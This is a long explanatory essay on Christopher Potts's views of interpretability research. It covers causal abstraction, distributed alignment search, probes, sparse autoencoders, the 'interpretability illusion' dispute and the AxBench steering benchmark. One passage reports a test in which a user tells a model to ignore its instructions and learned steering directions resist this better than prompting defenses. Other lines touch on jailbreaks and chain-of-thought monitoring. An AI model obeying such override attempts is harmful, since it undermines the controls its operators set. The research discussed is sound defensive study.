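# Christopher Potts on what interpretability can and cannot deliver

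## Who Potts is and the ideas his views depend on

Christopher Potts is a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford University. Much of his group's work is in interpretability, which explains a neural network's behavior by studying its internal states and computations. That behavior comes from millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training, not from handwritten rules that people could simply read. Potts thinks claims about a model's internals need support from causal experiments, and that researchers should judge a method by what it lets people do. He thinks the field adopted one popular method, the sparse autoencoder, before the evidence justified it. He also thinks interpretability has already helped engineers build better models but has so far done little to make those models safer.

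Potts's degrees are all in linguistics. According to his Stanford University profile, he earned his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2003, taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and came to Stanford in 2009. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists him as Professor of Linguistics and, by courtesy, of Computer Science. He became known for his work on meaning, including a 2005 book on what a sentence conveys in addition to its main point, for example through an aside or an insult.

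Potts's opinion of interpretability methods carries weight because he helped develop several of them. His publication list, *Papers*, shows him as co-author on four relevant lines of work. Causal abstraction (from 2021) is a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a network's computation. Distributed alignment search, or DAS (2023), searches inside a network for the counterpart of a variable in such a model. ReFT (2024) adapts a language model to a task by learning edits to its internal states without changing its weights. AxBench (2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for detecting concepts in models and controlling their output. Atticus Geiger and Zhengxuan Wu, who led the last three, both did their doctorates with Potts, as he notes in *Group*. He therefore has a stake in the matter when he criticizes sparse autoencoders, which compete with his own group's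 methods.

### Where he has said what

Five statements between 2023 and 2026 carry most of his public position.

- On October 11, 2023, he gave an online seminar for CLASP, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg. In the abstract, Potts (2023), in *Causal abstraction for faithful, human-interpretable model explanations*, reports that the best language models often arrive at interpretable, "quasi-symbolic" solutions to hard tasks. He adds that the field is far from being able to offer even narrow guarantees of safety.
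- On August 8, 2025, he posted a discussion paper for a meet-up that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire were organizing. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers six kinds of skeptic and concedes most to the one who says that interpretability is not helping with safety. He gave an extended version as a talk on November 7, which Potts lists in *Selected talks*.
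- On July 4, 2026, he published long annotations to his own rap song, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026). They hold his most detailed technical criticism of sparse autoencoders, and of causal methods too.
- On July 27, 2026, by the dates that Potts gives in *Curios*, a list of his posts and appearances, he wrote about monitoring chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer.
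- On September 1, 2026, he gave a talk that argues for a "data-centric approach to interpretability". Potts (2026), in *Creating and detecting subliminal learning effects on demand*, wants researchers to study how training examples cause behaviors, and to catch unwanted effects before they settle into a model's internal states.

Potts's views are in the annotations to the song, and the lyrics are not a safe guide to them. The song began as a joke about a feud between supporters of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and supporters of causal methods. Potts wrote a first verse against the autoencoders, declared it unanswerable, and added a second verse against his own side for balance. By the last chorus the singer has decided that "SAEs just deserve to rule", which is the reverse of what Potts argues everywhere else. In the annotations, he accepts as "a real concern" one complaint from the second verse,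 that his methods need artificial pairs of examples. He also takes back a line in the first verse, saying that it was not really fair to call a newer family of sparse methods "the same" as the old one.

His podcast appearances add little to what he says about interpretability in his posts and talks. His fullest podcast remarks are in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 877 transcript* (2026), from July 1, where he calls himself "a big booster" of the idea that interpretability will help people improve and control models. He says that models handle hard new cases because they have developed rich internal representations, many of them quite understandable to people. He later adds that the interpretability project is far along, with endless things still to learn. TWIML's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026) includes interpretability among its topics but is mainly about what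 users get for the money they spend on AI. Two other appearances were on different subjects, semantics and ChatGPT on Robinson's Podcast in May 2023 and unnoticed AI failures on Linear Digressions in July 2026.

### A toy model and seven terms

A language model passes each word of a sentence, or piece of a word, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for that word, called an *activation*. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the ideas. Suppose a toy model computes the activation (5, 5) for a word in a sentence about a bridge, and (8, −6) for a word in a sentence about something else.

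A *feature* is a concept that the network is taken to store, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose the toy model stores "this is about a bridge" along the direction (0.6, 0.8). You find how much of the feature an activation contains by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This gives 3 + 4 = 7 for (5, 5) and 4.8 − 4.8 = 0 for (8, −6). The first entry alone would be misleading, because it is larger in the activation that contains none of the feature. Potts traces the idea to Paul Smolensky, who proposed in 1986 that networks store information as patterns across many units.

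A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether they contain some piece of information. For example, researchers might collect activations from a thousand sentences, label each sentence as being about a bridge or not, and train the classifier to predict the labels. If it then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain that information. But the model may not use it, and researchers can't tell whether it does from the probe's accuracy alone.

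To find out, a researcher needs an *intervention*, which means changing the activation while the network runs and seeing what happens to the output. Taking the bridge feature out of (5, 5) means subtracting 7 times its direction, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). If the model now stops writing about bridges, the feature mattered. Potts warns in the annotations that "removing" is a loose word, because the researcher always replaces the old value with another. Among the simple replacements, he finds the average over many inputs easier to defend than zero. His own group mostly uses the value from a different input.

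*Steering* uses the same kind of edit to change what a model writes. Adding 10 times the bridge direction to (8, −6) gives (14, 2), and if the edit works, the model mentions bridges in a text that was unrelated to them. Anthropic did this to a real model in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

So far we have assumed that the bridge direction is known. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large set of candidate directions without labels and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then treat those directions as the model's features. In the toy case, a successful SAE would find (0.6, 0.8) and a second direction, (0.8, −0.6). It would rebuild (5, 5) as 7 times the first plus 1 times the second, and (8, −6) as 10 times the second, with all other weights at zero.

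In *circuits research*, Chris Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic try to break a network into features and the connections between them, so that people can follow how some features give rise to others. In an image model, for example, they might trace a car detector back to detectors for wheels and windows. Olah's colleague Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, compares trained networks to biological systems, which have robust structure but are also full of accidents of their history.

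The methods these terms describe overlap. *Causal abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), which Potts co-wrote, describes circuit analysis, SAEs, steering and DAS in one causal language. Potts writes in the annotations that it is unproductive to sort methods into causal and non-causal ones. A probe's weights, for instance, supply a direction for an intervention. He asks instead which conclusions each use of a method supports.

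### Even or odd

In 2023, Potts used an example about even and odd numbers to explain why researchers should look inside a model as well as test what it does. In the example, models that have passed every test so far turn out to be lookup tables that fail on new numbers.

A program takes a number written in words and outputs "even" or "odd". A tester tries *four*, *seven*, *twenty-one*, *thirty-two* and *fifty-eight*, and the program gets all five right. The tester then opens the program and finds a table with exactly those five entries, plus a rule that outputs "odd" for everything else. The program labels *twenty-two* odd and is wrong on 46 of the numbers from 1 to 99, but the five tests revealed none of these errors.

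A better program uses only the last word and has a table for *one* to *nine*, again with "odd" as the default. It passes the five old tests and also gets *twenty-two* right. It fails on *sixteen*, which is missing from its table, and on 12 other numbers below 100. If its author adds the words from *ten* to *nineteen* and the tens from *twenty* to *ninety*, the program is right on every number from 1 to 99. Tests in that range can't reveal that it still labels *one hundred* odd.

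A defender of testing can fairly reply that the tester chose badly. Random tests would have exposed the first program almost at once. They also support a statistical guarantee: if a model passes *n* random tests without an error, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*, so 300 clean tests put it below about 1%. This is a good answer to the first two programs but not to the third, because the guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and the third program goes wrong only outside that range. Potts and his co-authors have this situation in mind in a 2022 Stanford AI Lab post, *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*. They grant that behavioral tests can be highly informative, but say the trouble arises in deployment, where a model receives inputs unlike the ones its developers tried.

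Though Potts's argument doesn't require it, the table could also include *zero*, *hundred*, *thousand*, *million* and the other large units. The program would then be right about every whole number those words can express, because the last word always determines the answer. It would still be a lookup table, so the fault in the earlier programs was the gaps in their tables, not the use of tables. A person can see whether any gaps remain by reading the table, without running any tests.

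A neural network has no such table to read. Every weight can be inspected and every step is deterministic, so in one sense the explanation is already complete. But a person could follow the arithmetic from input to output and still have no idea whether the model will handle *one hundred* correctly.

### What an explanation should do

Potts sets six goals for an explanation of a model. It should be verifiably faithful to what the model does, understandable to people, and causal. It should also offer a way to improve the model, scale to large models, and make few assumptions about how the network encodes information.

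An explanation can easily be faithful or intelligible, but it is hard to make it both. The step-by-step arithmetic is perfectly faithful, and the 2022 post calls that kind of explanation valuable in the classroom, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether a model treats all groups fairly. A fluent paragraph about what some part of the network "represents" is intelligible but may be untrue. The goal is therefore a *verifiably* faithful explanation, which requires some check that the paragraph could fail. Because the explanation must also be causal, the check has to test whether the network uses what the explanation names. Naming something the network contains but never uses would not help anyone predict how it will handle the next input.

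The lookup tables also show a path to improvement, since anyone who sees that *sixteen* is missing knows what to add. In the 2025 essay, Potts writes that the best interpretability techniques tend to be those that people can use directly to improve models, and he urges the field to look for more of them. He admits that this favors some approaches and could narrow the field's mission, but calls it a research bet he likes.

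The toy example helps least with scale, since its nine-entry table takes seconds to read. According to the 2022 post, the set of hypotheses about which internal part of a large network plays which role is "astronomically large". At that time, the group was using probes and similar tools to guess which hypotheses were worth testing.

The sixth goal is awkward for almost everyone, including Potts. He notes in the annotations that both SAEs and DAS assume features are directions. That assumption fails in a 2024 paper from his own list, led by Róbert Csordás, on recurrent networks that learn to store sequences in non-linear representations. DAS also requires the researcher to write down a causal model of how the task might be solved beforehand, so it makes an assumption about what the network computes as well as how it stores the result.

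## Why Potts wants causal tests, and how this differs from circuits research

In *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of slides for his Stanford course, Potts shows how a probe can mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, using three hidden units. The first unit computes *x* + *y*, the second computes *x* + *y* + *z*, and the third copies *z*. The output takes the full sum from the second unit and multiplies the other two by zero.

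Suppose a researcher guesses that the network first adds *x* and *y*, keeps *z* separate, and then combines the two. Probes would appear to confirm this, since one unit holds *x* + *y* perfectly and another holds *z*, but an intervention contradicts it. On the input (1, 2, 3), the first unit holds 3 and the network outputs 6. If the researcher replaces that 3 with 9, the value the unit takes on (4, 5, 6), the output should rise to 12 under the guess, but it stays at 6. In the recorded lecture, Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 2* (2023), Potts credits probes with valuable insights but calls them "intrinsically limited", because he wants an analysis to reveal the causal mechanism behind a behavior.

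In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to refusals. If a probe on some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the layer's activations changes the refusal rate, they can claim that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They still can't claim that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold under a new jailbreak.

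An intervention supports a stronger claim than a probe does, though still a limited one. Potts therefore looks at how a researcher uses a method, not at whether the method counts as causal. For example, a researcher who reads off which features of a sparse autoencoder are active has a correlation, and can run a causal experiment by editing those features and feeding the rebuilt activation back into the model.

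### Swapping in a value from another input

The recipe that Potts's group follows has three steps.

1. State a causal hypothesis, in the form of a small program with named variables.
2. Align each variable with an activation in the network that might play its role.
3. Run interchange interventions: replace the activation with the value it takes on another input, and check whether the network's output changes as the program's would.

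Potts illustrates this with arithmetic. A model reads "2 * (3 + 5) =" and answers 16. The hypothesis is that it first computes the inner sum, 8, and stores it in some activation *h*. The researcher then runs the model on "3 * (2 + 1) =", where the inner sum is 3 and the answer 9, and copies *h* from this second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model now computes 2 × 3 and answers 6. Under rival hypotheses, the answer would be 24 if *h* holds the outer factor, 9 if it holds the final answer, and 16 if the model ignores it. A single 6 is only a bit of evidence, so Potts wants the result to hold for all relevant inputs.

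The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the program's prediction. The Stanford AI Lab post presents this as stricter than ordinary testing, because a network can answer every question correctly and still score badly. A network that had memorized the answer to each problem, like the lookup tables for even and odd numbers, would have no internal sum to swap.

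In the theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues get from a network to a program through three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. In the arithmetic case, the researcher ignores most of the network, treats the thousands of numbers in *h* as one variable, and treats every pattern *h* takes when the inner sum is 3 as the value 3. The program is a faithful abstraction if interventions on it and on the network always have matching results. If they match only sometimes, the accuracy score measures how good the approximation is. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and set every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy, so they can hold claims about networks to a very strict experimental standard.

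### Distributed alignment search

Swapping a whole activation is too crude if the same neurons hold several things at once. DAS swaps only the part that lies along chosen directions. If *b* is the activation on the base input and *s* the activation on the source input, the edit is

b := b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

where the rows of *R* are perpendicular directions of length one. *Rb* and *Rs* say how much of each direction the two activations contain. The edit adds the difference to the base, so that the base ends up with the source's amount.

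If *R* = (1, 1)/√2, the base is (2, 0) and the source is (3, 5), then *Rb* is 2/√2 and *Rs* is 8/√2. Multiplying the difference, 6/√2, by *R* gives (3, 3), and adding that to the base gives (5, 3). *R* tracks the sum of the two entries, which has changed from 2 to 8, the source's value. The perpendicular direction tracks the first entry minus the second, which is still 2.

DAS learns *R* by trial and error. For each pair of inputs, the program supplies the answer the network should give after the swap. If the network gives a different answer, the training procedure uses the error to adjust *R* without changing the network's weights. Researchers commonly repeat this for nearly every activation in the network and use accuracy on test examples to estimate how far the variable is present at each place.

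### Does the search find structure that isn't there?

A method that learns its own directions and tries them nearly everywhere may succeed by luck or because the method itself is powerful. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple probe still predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. They cite similar results for sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction.

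One problem with probes is that they can learn the task themselves instead of revealing what the model has learned. Potts teaches a remedy from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who gave each word a random but fixed label and trained probes to predict it. A flexible probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, so its high score was weak evidence about the model. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, respectively.

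DAS needs the same kind of check, and Potts says his group has compared it with random baselines since its first experiments. His main defense is to test a learned direction on new kinds of examples. He reports that the structure found in random networks doesn't generalize to such examples in any meaningful way. He admits that training on every relevant example would give the strongest evidence that a direction works, but would leave no new cases for telling real structure from spurious. Méloux and colleagues also favor comparison with a random network, but call it "a very low bar".

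Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that trained networks raise a subtler problem, because a DAS direction can change the output in exactly the expected way without being what the model normally uses. Their toy network turns an input *x* into the hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results. It therefore returns *x*, and the output depends only on the third value. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third value unchanged. Yet it changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5, as if the direction stored the input.

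It does so only by combining a value that tracks the input but can't affect the output with one that could affect the output but is zero for every input. The patch uses variation in the first value to make the second nonzero, which creates a path from input to output that the network never uses by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and must supply "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. In a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, DAS found a direction that reduced the model's log-odds in favor of the right name by 46.7%. Part of that direction can't affect the output, because the next set of weights cancels it, so removing that part should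 have changed little. Instead, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They don't conclude that DAS is useless. In the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, DAS found a direction that changed the model's answer in 74.8% of cases, and in 63.1% after the same removal.

Wu, Geiger, Potts and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. Their best argument is that the suspect direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They routinely see much higher scores in their own work, such as about 85% on a simple reasoning task in the model Alpaca. They add that a change in log-odds can look large without changing the model's answer, as when the probability of the right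 name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the log-odds fall by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that parts of a network often contribute to the same task and that three components with an effect of that size would together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, for training each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that merely returns the source's answer would then get a perfect score, and nobody would know whether it worked on other facts. This criticism is fair, and Potts likewise demands that his own method be tested on new cases.

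Their mathematical argument is less convincing. They take the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which both sides consider genuine, and remove the part that can't affect the output. Patching 5 into 1 along the remainder gives only 1.8, so the genuine direction appears to fail the critics' test. But the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than one unit, and the patching formula requires a length of one. After rescaling, the patch gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues note that the critics' code does this rescaling, but they say it would make the failure worse. The illusory direction also passes, so the test can't distinguish the two in a network this small.

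By 2026 Potts was less sure that the disputed structure matters, though he still thinks it is mathematically real. He asks whether you would care if you could sing beautiful arias only under impossible cosmic circumstances. He grants that a pathway no input can activate may not be relevant. His own goals for an explanation suggest that it usually isn't, since such a pathway can't affect how the model handles its next input.

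Another difficulty is that no input to the toy network produces the patched state (3, 2, 1). Potts and his co-authors found in a 2026 paper led by Grant that activations after an intervention always diverge from natural ones in non-trivial ways. They developed a variant of DAS that reduces the divergence while keeping the effect on the output. Potts adds that sparse autoencoders also cause divergence whenever a researcher replaces an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

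He has no comparable answer to a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues. DAS looks only for directions, but a researcher could also use non-linear maps to look for variables. According to Potts, the proof shows that very powerful methods of this kind can find arbitrary structure in a network. In the arithmetic example, a map with no limits on its shape could match "outer factor 2, inner sum 3" to any activation from which the network happens to output 6. The swap would then succeed even if the network had never computed an inner sum. Potts says this problem seems to "cut very deep", since even a hard test on new cases won't rule it out.

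The maps have to be limited somehow. Geiger and colleagues propose that well-behaved interventions should obey two rules: edits to different variables can be made in any order, and when the same variable is edited twice, only the later edit counts. Potts describes this as one step forward in a vast space. Allowing only directions is a stricter limit, but it would miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, like those in the Csordás paper. A successful swap is therefore evidence for a mechanism only when combined with an assumption about how the network stores information, and that assumption needs its own support.

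Potts also concedes that the need for matched pairs of examples can bias a test in favor of the hypothesis. Swapping the inner sum is easy between "2 * (3 + 5)" and "3 * (2 + 1)", but "(1 + 2) * (3 + 5)" has two inner sums, so what to swap is much less clear. A researcher who leaves out such cases tests the hypothesis only where it fits, and a high accuracy score would not reveal this.

### How circuits research differs

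Circuits researchers mostly find the parts of a network that carry a behavior and then interpret them, an approach Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". Potts begins with a candidate program and then looks for its variables in the network, which makes his approach "what-then-where".

Both groups have studied the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues used circuit analysis to trace the signal about name position to four attention heads, the components that move information between words, in two neighboring layers of GPT-2. Wu and colleagues began with a program that has a yes-or-no variable for whether the repeated name came first, and used DAS to look for that variable. They too found that the signal emerges mainly from attention in the later layer, and that leaving out the two heads Wang and colleagues had identified there did the most damage. But each of those heads alone gave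 an accuracy of 0%, and the two together stayed below 20%, so the layer's other heads mattered too.

Here the two approaches complemented each other. A researcher who starts from a program has a test they can fail, but finds only mechanisms that somebody has thought of. Starting from the network can reveal unexpected mechanisms, but makes it easier to fit a story to the parts afterwards. Neither approach guarantees a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive studies of toy models in which both produced several incompatible explanations of the same behavior.

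Circuits research also uses interventions, so they aren't what sets Potts's approach apart. Makelov and colleagues call activation patching, their name for the interchange intervention, a "workhorse" of circuit analysis. Circuit analysis is itself one of the methods that causal abstraction covers. Joshi and colleagues class circuit discovery as interventional evidence, but warn that disabling a circuit shows only an effect on the prompts tested and doesn't prove that the behavior has no other source.

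Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic defend qualitative research in interpretability. As Potts summarizes their case, researchers are still working out the field's goals, so they need room to explore without benchmarks, fixed metrics or settled conventions about what counts as a result. Potts is sympathetic but wary, partly because he began in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky called his 1995 approach to grammar a "program" and linguists joke that it still hasn't become a theory.

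Potts's main argument for benchmarks is that they let an outsider with a strange idea win attention by doing well on them. Without benchmarks, he says, attention follows fashion, and popular groups get it whatever they do. He shares Olah and Jermyn's worry that benchmarks encourage people to refine old ideas, but thinks the solution is to keep making new benchmarks. His group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, and he thinks Anthropic could produce a new variant every week.

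That answers the complaint that benchmarks freeze a field, but not the worry that researchers may not yet know what to measure. In the dispute over GPT-2, for example, both groups looked at the same result but disagreed about whether DAS had found anything, largely because one counted changed answers and the other measured changes in log-odds. A benchmark would have had to choose one of these measures.

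The two sides also differ in how much of a network they hope to explain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes Olah's research as an attempt to open the black box and "understand all its pieces". Causal abstraction can succeed with much less, since the program it tests for may cover only part of what the network does.

On December 1, 2025, a team led by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the illusion paper, gave up the larger ambition of reverse-engineering models. In their post, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, they argued that the original plan had done too little for its near-term goals. Joshi and colleagues write that under the new program, researchers should make progress on measurable proxies for their goals and need not aim to explain behavior from a model's internals.

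Potts judges methods by their usefulness, but he thinks about four years was far too short a trial for reverse engineering a large language model, which might take 40 years, or even 400. He also regrets that the post made people he knows more skeptical of interpretability as a whole. He does agree that smaller wins are much more effective if the purpose is safety. In his 2025 essay, Potts had urged the field to diversify away from safety and to invest in deep theory as well as practical gains. Joshi and colleagues give a reason to pursue both theory and practical gains. A team that improves a proxy without knowing why it improved can't tell when the improvement will carry over to new conditions.

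## Finding features without labels, and the steering test

Unlike DAS, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a hypothesis in advance. Potts thinks the basic idea is reasonable, but he doubts that the directions an SAE finds deserve the trust people placed in them.

An SAE encodes an activation *x* as a much longer list of numbers, *h*, and then decodes *h* into a reconstruction, *x′*:

h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

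x′ = W_D h + b_D

Training sets the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. Each column of *W_D* is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry, or unit, of *h* gives its strength. The function *f* turns many entries into zeros. The simplest choice, ReLU, does this to every negative entry, while a variant called TopK keeps only the *k* largest. A typical training procedure minimizes

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

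The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the entries in *h*, and λ sets the weight of that sum.

### Potts's objections

Sparsity makes an SAE's reconstruction less faithful. In the toy model, an SAE rebuilt (5, 5) exactly, as 7 times the bridge direction plus 1 times a second direction. If only one unit may be active, the closest it can get is (4.2, 5.6), which loses whatever the second direction represented. Without pressure towards sparsity, an SAE could learn to copy its input, because *h* has more entries than *x*, but a copy would explain nothing. Researchers can measure the loss of faithfulness by putting *x′* back into the model and seeing how much the output changes, but Potts says they usually care more about whether the features look interpretable.

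The features are also not unique. Two units with activation 2 that point in the same direction can represent the same concept as one unit with activation 4, and the L1 penalty is 4 either way. Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at one, so two units that point in different directions need a total activation above 4 to produce the same vector. The L1 penalty therefore gives some protection against splitting, but other ambiguities remain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them.

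In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

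This supports Potts on uniqueness, but the L1 penalty doesn't seem to be the main cause. SAEs trained with it agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the disagreement to the many local optima in SAE training, where different starting points lead to different solutions.

Potts's third objection is that a concept missing from an SAE's fixed dictionary may still be present in the model. An SAE has a set number of units, the space of concepts is probably infinite, and nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most general or most common ones. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a unit for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the unit paired with it in the second SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model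 had no feature for those country names, and could have checked only by changing something and training again.

Finding features without labels still involves some supervision. If the features don't look as expected, researchers adjust the settings and try again, which Potts considers an informal kind of supervised learning. They also choose the training data. Potts cites a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on data from a task outperformed general-purpose SAEs on that task.

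Researchers then have to work out what each unit means. There are too many units for people to label, so researchers usually show another language model some texts that activate a unit and ask for a description. They can check whether a model can use the description to predict when the unit will be active, but Potts says even a perfect score would show only that the text is enough to identify the pattern. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) cites a 2023 paper from Potts's group as evidence that such descriptions cover texts that don't activate the unit and miss texts that do.

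His last objection is cost. He estimates the price of training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, as follows.

1. Gemma Scope used over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, which was 3.14 × 10²³ operations. That gives about 6.3 × 10²².
2. A chip with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, running at half its peak, would need 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or 175,000 hours.
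3. At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, this comes to $210,000–350,000.

The estimate leaves out the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and of storing about 20 pebibytes of them. But it covers a whole collection of SAEs, which other researchers can now use without training their own. The cost matters most to someone who needs to retrain, for example because a concept is missing from the existing SAEs.

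### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic made a version of its model Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in all its answers. The team found an SAE unit for the bridge and held it at a high value while the model ran. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the procedure: encode the activation, set the chosen unit to a value α, decode, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Most of this cancels out. If *d* is the unit's decoder direction and *h_d* its original value, the result is

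x + (α − h_d)d

The edit therefore adds a multiple of one direction, and errors in reconstructing the rest of the activation don't affect it. Using this edit to test SAEs raises the question of whether *d* works better than a direction found with less effort, or than asking the model to mention the bridge.

Potts complains that people declared a win without making those comparisons. On August 5, 2024, he wrote on Twitter that "the rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature to me", because there was no record of empirical successes to justify neglecting the alternatives. He recalls junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability, which he compares to thinking that carpentry means hammers. He argues that even someone willing to act on a strong theoretical case before the evidence arrives should have pursued several approaches, because the theoretical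 case for SAEs was shaky.

### AxBench

His group then ran the comparison in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), testing the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, released in 2024, at two layers each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the published labels of the Gemma Scope SAEs, so every concept had a unit that supposedly represented it.

Each concept had 144 training examples. For half of them, GPT-4o mini wrote a response to an instruction and included the concept in it. The other half were Gemma's ordinary responses. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the full set for a concept cost under a cent.

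In the detection test, each method scored texts for how strongly a concept was present. The test included hard cases, such as texts that used a word in a different sense from the intended one. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, Gemma answered ten everyday instructions per concept while a steering method pushed it to include the concept. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose how hard to push and the other five to compute the score. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0, as when a fluent essay about the bridge ignores the user's instruction.

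These were the main competitors:

- *Prompting*: another model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes before the user's request.
- *LoRA* and *LoReFT*: two forms of light fine-tuning. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the weights, while LoReFT, a version of ReFT, edits the activations.
- *Difference-in-means*: average the activations for examples with the concept, and subtract the average for those without it.
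- *Probe*: use the weights of a linear probe as the direction.
- *ReFT-r1*: a new method from the AxBench paper that learns one direction, *w*, for both tests. It detects the concept with ReLU(*x* · *w*). During training, it averages the *k* highest detection scores in a text, adds that multiple of *w* to the activations, and adjusts *w* to make the responses with the concept more likely.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) | Steering win rate against SAE |
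|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested | 89.0% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 | 50.0% |
| SAE, unit chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.917 | 48.8% |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 43.0% |

These are averages over the four layers. The win rates come from the paper's results table; its text gives higher figures for ReFT-r1 (88.0%) and difference-in-means (61.6%).

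SAEs as people normally use them did badly at detection. Even a classifier that only counted words did better, reaching 0.914. But when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best unit for each concept, the SAE reached 0.917, so much of the problem lay in the labels. Choosing units this way did not improve steering. The probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept well isn't necessarily a good one for steering.

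Potts's group has since improved steering, though without SAEs. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained directions on pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. The aim was for the model to favor the response with the concept when the direction was added, and the other response when it was removed. On the smaller Gemma 2 model, the best versions beat prompting, for example by 0.798 to 0.698 at one layer. On larger models prompting stayed ahead. On Gemma 3 27B, for example, prompting scored 1.547 and the best single direction scored 1.269.

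In one test in the same paper, intervening inside the model had a clear advantage over prompting. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B to avoid certain behaviors, and a user then told it to ignore that instruction. On a similar 0–2 scale, the learned direction scored 0.734 for suppressing the behavior, against 0.275 for the better of two prompting defenses. The paper reuses AxBench's SAE steering scores, so it doesn't show whether SAEs could have improved too.

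### Better features and better labels

Arad and colleagues think AxBench used the wrong SAE units. Some units mainly respond to the input, while others mainly influence what the model writes next, and few do both. For example, a unit in an early layer was active on the word "primary", and amplifying it more strongly eventually made the model repeat "school". A unit in a later layer never responded to "hair" in the input, but amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

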